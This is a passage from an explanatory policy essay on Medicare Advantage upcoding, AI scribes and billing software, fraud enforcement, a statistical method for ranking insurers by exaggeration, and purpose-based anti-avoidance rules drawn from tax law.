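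CMS estimates that the audit changes could bring in about $9 billion for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). That is about two-fifths of the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to extra coding in 2026. The two estimates use different methods, but the gap is consistent with the view that medical records support many of the extra diagnoses. Audits can't recover payments for supported diagnoses, or any of the larger sum that insurers gain from favourable selection.

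CMS accepts no more than two records for each audited condition because it considers one valid record enough to justify payment. Scribe software that drafts a properly worded sentence about every old diagnosis at every visit could therefore help an insurer pass its audits while patients' care stays the same. CMS plans to buy AI tools for its auditors and have human coders make any decision that could lead to a repayment. The tools will help auditors find missing evidence faster, but they won't show whether a well-written sentence reflects real care.

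### Inspectors and lawsuits

The health department's inspector general conducts separate audits. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that two of them, of a Humana plan and a UnitedHealthcare plan in Wisconsin, found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years. *The Audit Storm Coming for Medicare Advantage, and Why You Should Care*, a sponsored NewsX article, lists three smaller audits from early 2026 in which between 81% and 91% of the sampled cases had unsupported codes. The most common mistake was coding a past illness, such as a stroke years earlier, as a current one. These audits focus on diagnoses that are often wrong, so the percentages don't apply to Medicare Advantage coding in general.

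Fines come mainly from the False Claims Act, under which the government can claim three times its losses. The Act also lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. Whistleblowers are useful in software cases because an employee who has seen how a vendor ranks its suggestions knows things that no outside auditor could learn from a finished bill.

NewsX reports two large Medicare Advantage settlements in 2026, for $556 million in January and $117.7 million in March. The second was with Aetna, according to the American Hospital Association, which cites a Justice Department announcement. The association also reports that Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare in May, alleging that it defrauded the state's Medicaid programme. At the start of the year, the Justice Department was also pursuing cases against UnitedHealthcare and Anthem, according to Mondaq's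 *Medicare Advantage Under The Microscope*.

A common allegation in such cases is one-way chart review, which adds missing codes but never removes unsupported ones. An insurer that wanted accurate records would correct both kinds of error, so one-way review is some evidence of the insurer's purpose, which makes it a useful target for the law.

The size of a settlement doesn't show how well it deters, because that also depends on how much the company gained. Aetna's $117.7 million payment would only have cancelled a gain of the same size, but it would have been almost three times a gain of $40 million. Companies usually settle without admitting liability, so the public rarely learns how much they gained.

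### What drives prosecution

Leder-Luis and Malani reviewed research on what enforcement achieves, and some of the results are much better than the deterrence formula would suggest. One study examined lawsuits over heart defibrillators that doctors had implanted in patients who didn't need them. The settlements totalled $280 million, but the fall in unnecessary operations saved about $2.8 billion. Leder-Luis's research found a similar ratio, with settlements of about $1.9 billion deterring some $19 billion in spending. Those cases included hospitals that exploited a loophole in Medicare's extra payments for unusually expensive patients.

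A lawsuit probably has this effect because it changes what other hospitals believe about *p*. After one hospital pays for a particular practice, the rest know that prosecutors understand it. But researchers have mostly studied large, successful cases, and the ratio may be lower for ordinary ones. A practice with no clear victim and good paperwork may never lead to a case.

Lawsuits work less well against small companies, which can close before they pay. In the formula, F can't exceed what the company owns. Leder-Luis and Malani conclude that checks before payment work better than lawsuits when many small firms commit the fraud, as with the ambulance companies that drove dialysis patients who didn't need an ambulance. The same reasoning would apply to a small software vendor that couldn't repay what its customers had overbilled.

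Prosecutors' priorities also determine *p*. Leder-Luis and Malani argue that the number of cases depends on prosecutors' budgets and on how much money, political credit or career advancement fraud cases bring compared with other work. They collected 5,663 Justice Department press releases about health care fraud from 2013 to 2023 and found a steady rate of about 500 a year. Pain medicine appeared most often, probably because of the opioid crisis. If software makes fraud more common and this rate does not rise, the press releases will cover a smaller share of the fraud.

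More prosecution isn't always better. One study in the review found that for-profit hospices broke the rules by admitting patients who weren't close enough to death, yet this may have saved public money and improved the patients' quality of life. An enforcement agency that measures itself by convictions would still count a conviction in such a case as a success.

The government also relies on insurers to report fraud by doctors and other providers. In 2025, insurers reported such fraud under fewer than half of their contracts for Medicare Advantage and Medicare drug plans, according to TechTarget's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*. The November proposal would make these reports compulsory from 2028. That should expose new schemes sooner, but insurers would be reporting the companies whose bills they pay, and the requirement would not reveal insurers' own exaggeration.

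### Ranking insurers by how much they exaggerate

Auditors can't tell which insurers exaggerate most from diagnosis counts alone, because the insurer with the most diagnoses may simply have the sickest members. *Who's Gaming the System?*, a 2024 paper by Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, proposes a way to separate exaggeration from illness.

They assume that each insurer chooses a reported rate of diagnosis *d* to maximise:

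R(d) − λ·c(d − d*)

R is the payment, *d** is the true rate among the insurer's members, and *c* is the cost of exaggerating, including the risk of punishment. The number λ measures the insurer's reluctance to exaggerate, so an insurer with a low λ is likely to do it. Nobody can calculate λ from the reported rate alone, because the true rate is unknown.

In the paper's example, the payment equals *d* and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. λ is 10 for insurer A and 30 for insurer B.

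| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of the diagnosis | 5% | 12% |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Exaggeration | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Rate it would report for A's members | 10% | 6.7% |

An auditor who looked only at reported rates would audit B, although A exaggerates three times as much. The last row ranks them correctly because it compares what each would report for the same people. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this comparison always ranks insurers correctly by λ.

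Nobody can observe what insurer B would have reported for insurer A's members, so a statistical model must estimate it. The model is fitted to data on how each insurer codes people with given characteristics, then used to predict how B would have coded people like A's members. This is repeated for every pair of insurers. The method ranks insurers by how much they exaggerate, but it doesn't measure the amount.

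Chang and colleagues tested the new method on artificial data with 20 insurers, where they knew which were the worst offenders. When insurers' members differed a lot, auditing the seven insurers that the best version ranked worst caught 86% of the five worst offenders. The best of the standard methods, which look for unusual data, caught 52%. Ranking by reported rates did worse than choosing at random. When all the insurers had similar members, the version that had caught 86% did slightly worse than the same standard method, but two other versions still beat that standard method.

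The test on real data was much weaker. Chang and colleagues had no records from private insurers, so they ranked US states using diabetes diagnoses among 37,893 people in traditional Medicare. They then checked this ranking against 104 facts about each state's health care. As they expected, states ranked as exaggerating more tended to have more for-profit providers. However, only one of the positive correlations was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.036). With 104 comparisons, we would expect two or three significant positive correlations by chance, so this result is no real evidence that the method works.

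Its assumptions are also hard to meet in Medicare Advantage. The model needs data on everything about members that affects both their choice of insurer and their diagnoses, but favourable selection occurs because risk scores miss some of those differences. It also treats every remaining difference in coding as exaggeration, so an insurer whose doctors are better at finding diabetes would appear to be exaggerating. The obvious way to adjust for members' health is to use their earlier diagnoses, as Chang and colleagues did, but in Medicare Advantage the insurers supplied those diagnoses. An insurer that exaggerated last year would therefore appear to have sicker members this year and would look more honest than it was. Adjusting for prescriptions or laboratory results would be safer.

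Chang and colleagues recommend running the method alongside existing audits before anyone acts on its results. A good test would be for CMS to rank insurers, audit random samples from all of them, and see whether those at the top of the ranking had more unsupported codes. Now that CMS intends to audit every contract, the ranking would be most useful for deciding how many records to check from each, but it would be a poor basis for penalties.

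### Rules for scribes and coding software

Rules can also apply to the software before a bill is created. Dai and colleagues recommend that health systems switch off any setting that accepts a scribe's suggestions automatically, so that a clinician has to review each diagnosis and billing item. The American Hospital Association also calls human validation essential.

Requiring a doctor to approve each code makes someone responsible for it, but approval takes time. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends 15 seconds on each of five suggestions per patient loses 25 minutes a day, much of the time the scribe saved. Under this time pressure, many doctors will approve suggestions without much thought. A hospital could track how often each doctor refuses a suggestion, but doctors could meet a minimum rate by refusing a few at random. It would do better to limit the number of suggestions and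 rank them by their importance for treatment.

Comparing recordings with signed notes is a stronger check, because the doctor and patient usually speak before the software writes anything. It doesn't need many recordings: if 2% of visits produce a note with a diagnosis that nobody discussed, a random sample of 150 visits has a 95% chance of including at least one such visit. The check would be weaker if software prompted doctors to mention each old diagnosis aloud, so auditors would also need the log of prompts. Patients would have to accept that strangers might listen to some of their appointments.

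Dai and colleagues also want policymakers or large health systems to certify scribes that meet documentation standards, and to require disclosure of which text AI drafted. To certify a scribe, a laboratory could run it on recorded visits for which a panel of doctors had agreed the correct notes and codes. The laboratory would need to count missed diagnoses as well as unsupported ones, or a scribe could score well by writing very little. It would also need to keep the recordings secret and replace them regularly, so that vendors couldn't tune their products to the test. Finally, it would need to test the settings that hospitals use, because a vendor could otherwise submit a cautious version for certification and sell customers a more lucrative one.

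Labels on AI-drafted text would help auditors compare notes with and without it. The labels will become less useful as AI scribes spread, because they can't separate the two groups once nearly every note has one. Telling patients about the recording is meant to protect their trust. It does little to prevent exaggeration, since few patients see the codes on their bills.

The way hospitals pay for software may matter more than any of these checks. A vendor that receives 10% of the extra revenue earns $800 when its software adds a complication worth $8,000 to the hospital, and nothing when it removes one. A flat fee removes that direct incentive. The hospital can still choose whichever product brings in the most money, so a ban on revenue shares would also need a rule about how hospitals select software. Dai and colleagues advise buyers to judge products by clinical and operational results instead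 of billing levels, and to write refunds into contracts in case payers respond by cutting payments.

A refund clause could also cover mistakes. If a vendor had to return its share and pay a penalty whenever an audit rejected a code, the deterrence formula would apply to it too, but it would also have a reason to help customers defend doubtful codes. It would be better to pay the vendor equally for correcting errors in either direction, provided that someone else decides what counts as an error.

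### Repairing rules before they do much damage

Lawful exploitation ends only when someone changes the rule. Suppose a hospital spends $500,000 updating its software to apply a newly profitable reading of the medical coding guidelines, and earns an extra $100,000 a month. The investment pays if the loophole lasts more than five months. A regulator that closed loopholes within four months would make the investment unprofitable without audits or fines. But if AI cuts the cost to $50,000, the hospital breaks even in two weeks, and no legislature or agency can consult the public and change a rule that fast.

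Regular revision still limits the total loss. Medicare updates its hospital categories and prices every year, which gives officials a regular chance to remove a code that hospitals have begun to overuse. But a timetable doesn't guarantee a serious review. Congress created the US tax credit for research in 1981 as a temporary measure and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Each revision also invites lobbying, as happened when CMS dropped its new risk weights. Honest hospitals must also retrain staff and update software each time. Revisions work best when they follow a formula and officials can't easily postpone them.

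Finding loopholes before a rule takes effect would be cheaper than finding them afterwards. A regulator could give a draft to several language models and teams of billing experts, tell them to earn as much as possible within its wording, and have independent specialists judge the results. It would then repair the draft and repeat the test. The regulator should also test every version on ordinary, honest cases to see whether it blocks them. In SocioHack, new patches eventually blocked nearly every plan to exploit the rules, but nobody checked how much legitimate conduct they would also have blocked.

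The evidence that models could find loopholes in this way comes from experiments with old laws, in which they rediscovered many loopholes that people had already closed. A fairer test would use recent laws whose loopholes came to light only after the model's training ended. The testers would count how many loopholes the model found and how many false alarms the experts had to read. If a model proposed 1,000 loopholes, of which 50 were real, and an expert spent two hours at $200 an hour checking each of the 1,000, the review would cost $400,000, or $8,000 per real loophole. That is little for a rule that governs billions of dollars in payments.

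Publishing a draft lets everyone else search it for loopholes too, including insurers, which gain more from a loophole by saying nothing during the consultation. The regulator could pay outsiders for the loopholes they report, as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. A reward of $100,000 won't persuade an insurer that expects to make $50 million from the loophole, but it could attract academics, or a rival that expects to lose members to whoever uses the loophole first. The regulator would also need to guard its list of unrepaired loopholes, which would be worth a great deal to the companies it regulates.

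### Rules that look to purpose

Tax law can deal with unforeseen loopholes through a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel a tax advantage when a transaction follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. Because the anti-avoidance rule applies from the day of the transaction, the government can recover the money without first changing the specific rule that was exploited. In the deterrence formula, the anti-avoidance rule raises *p* above zero for conduct that would otherwise be lawful.

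Canada has had such a rule since 1988. To apply it, the government must show that a transaction abused the object, spirit and purpose of the provisions it relied on. Between 2005 and 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada decided six leading cases under the rule, and the government won four. In the last of these, Deans Knight had about $90 million in unused losses and deductions, which would lose most of their value if another company took control of the company. An investor arranged to benefit from them without acquiring legal control. The court held that this defeated the purpose of the restriction.

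The Deans Knight ruling came more than ten years after the company first claimed the losses. Four of the six cases were won, so even the strongest can go either way, though disputes that reach a supreme court are usually close. It is much harder to know how many schemes the rule has prevented, because nobody records a transaction that a company's lawyers advised against.

Until 2024 Canada's rule carried no penalty, so a company that lost a case generally owed only the tax it had avoided, plus interest. Other countries add a charge on top of the tax. The table applies the deterrence formula to several rules, ignoring interest and legal costs. The last column is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance that the government wins.

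| Rule | Charge on top of repayment | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage payment audits | None | 100% |
| Canada's anti-avoidance rule before 2024 | None | 100% |
| Canada's rule since 2024 | 25% | 80% |
| US economic substance rule, scheme not disclosed | 40% | 71% |
| UK anti-avoidance rule | 60% | 63% |
| False Claims Act, triple damages | 200% | 33% |

None of the tax penalties is large enough to deter a company that expects to win half the time. The US rule, which Congress wrote into law in 2010, denies benefits to some transactions that have no real effect or purpose apart from tax. Its penalty falls from 40% to 20% if the taxpayer discloses the transaction. Canada also waives its penalty for companies that disclose. Lower penalties weaken deterrence slightly, but disclosure helps the authorities repair the rules by alerting them early to schemes they might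 otherwise take years to find.

Purpose-based rules need repair too. Australia strengthened its purpose-based tax rule in 2013 after the tax office lost a series of cases. Companies had successfully argued that, without the disputed scheme, they would have done something else that was also untaxed.

### Who should judge purpose

A similar rule for medical billing might let Medicare recover money when a hospital or insurer adopts a coding practice mainly to raise payments and the practice does nothing for patients. Software would make that purpose easier to prove, because investigators may be able to tell from its settings and logs whether it ranked diagnoses by price. But hospitals would soon learn to record a clinical reason for every setting, much as tax advisers record a commercial reason for every transaction. Language models can easily write such reasons, so the rule would have to be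 based on what changed for patients.

The main drawback of a purpose-based rule is uncertainty. A doctor who records mild anaemia under the present guidelines can look up whether the code is allowed. Under the new rule, the same doctor might have to guess how an official would judge the code years later, and might leave out real diagnoses to be safe. Large hospital groups can pay lawyers to advise them, but a rural clinic probably can't. It would be fairer to apply the rule only to practices that a company adopts across thousands of patients, and to leave individual clinical decisions to ordinary audits.

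Discretion creates another danger, since a payer that could reject any bill because of its purpose would have a strong reason to do so. To limit this, the UK requires its tax authority to consult an independent panel before acting against a tax arrangement, and lets it act only if the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". That test protects honest taxpayers well but catches only extreme schemes. The panel's first opinion, in 2017, went against the taxpayer in a case where a company had paid its staff through purchases of gold. A panel of doctors and coding experts who worked for neither hospitals nor insurers could play the same role in medical billing.

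Even an accurate test can burden many honest parties when exploiters are a minority. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospitals use an abusive coding practice. A test that identifies 80 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 90 innocent hospitals and 80 guilty ones. The test could still be a good way to choose which hospitals to investigate, as long as flagged hospitals keep receiving payments until someone has read their records.

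Publishing such a test would help the 90 innocent hospitals understand and challenge the result, but the other 100 would also learn what to avoid. Exam boards face the same problem, so they publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret. A payer could likewise publish its standard for a valid diagnosis, the penalties and the right of appeal, but choose records to audit at random and change its screening models without notice. Hospitals could then prepare for an audit only by keeping good records for all their patients.
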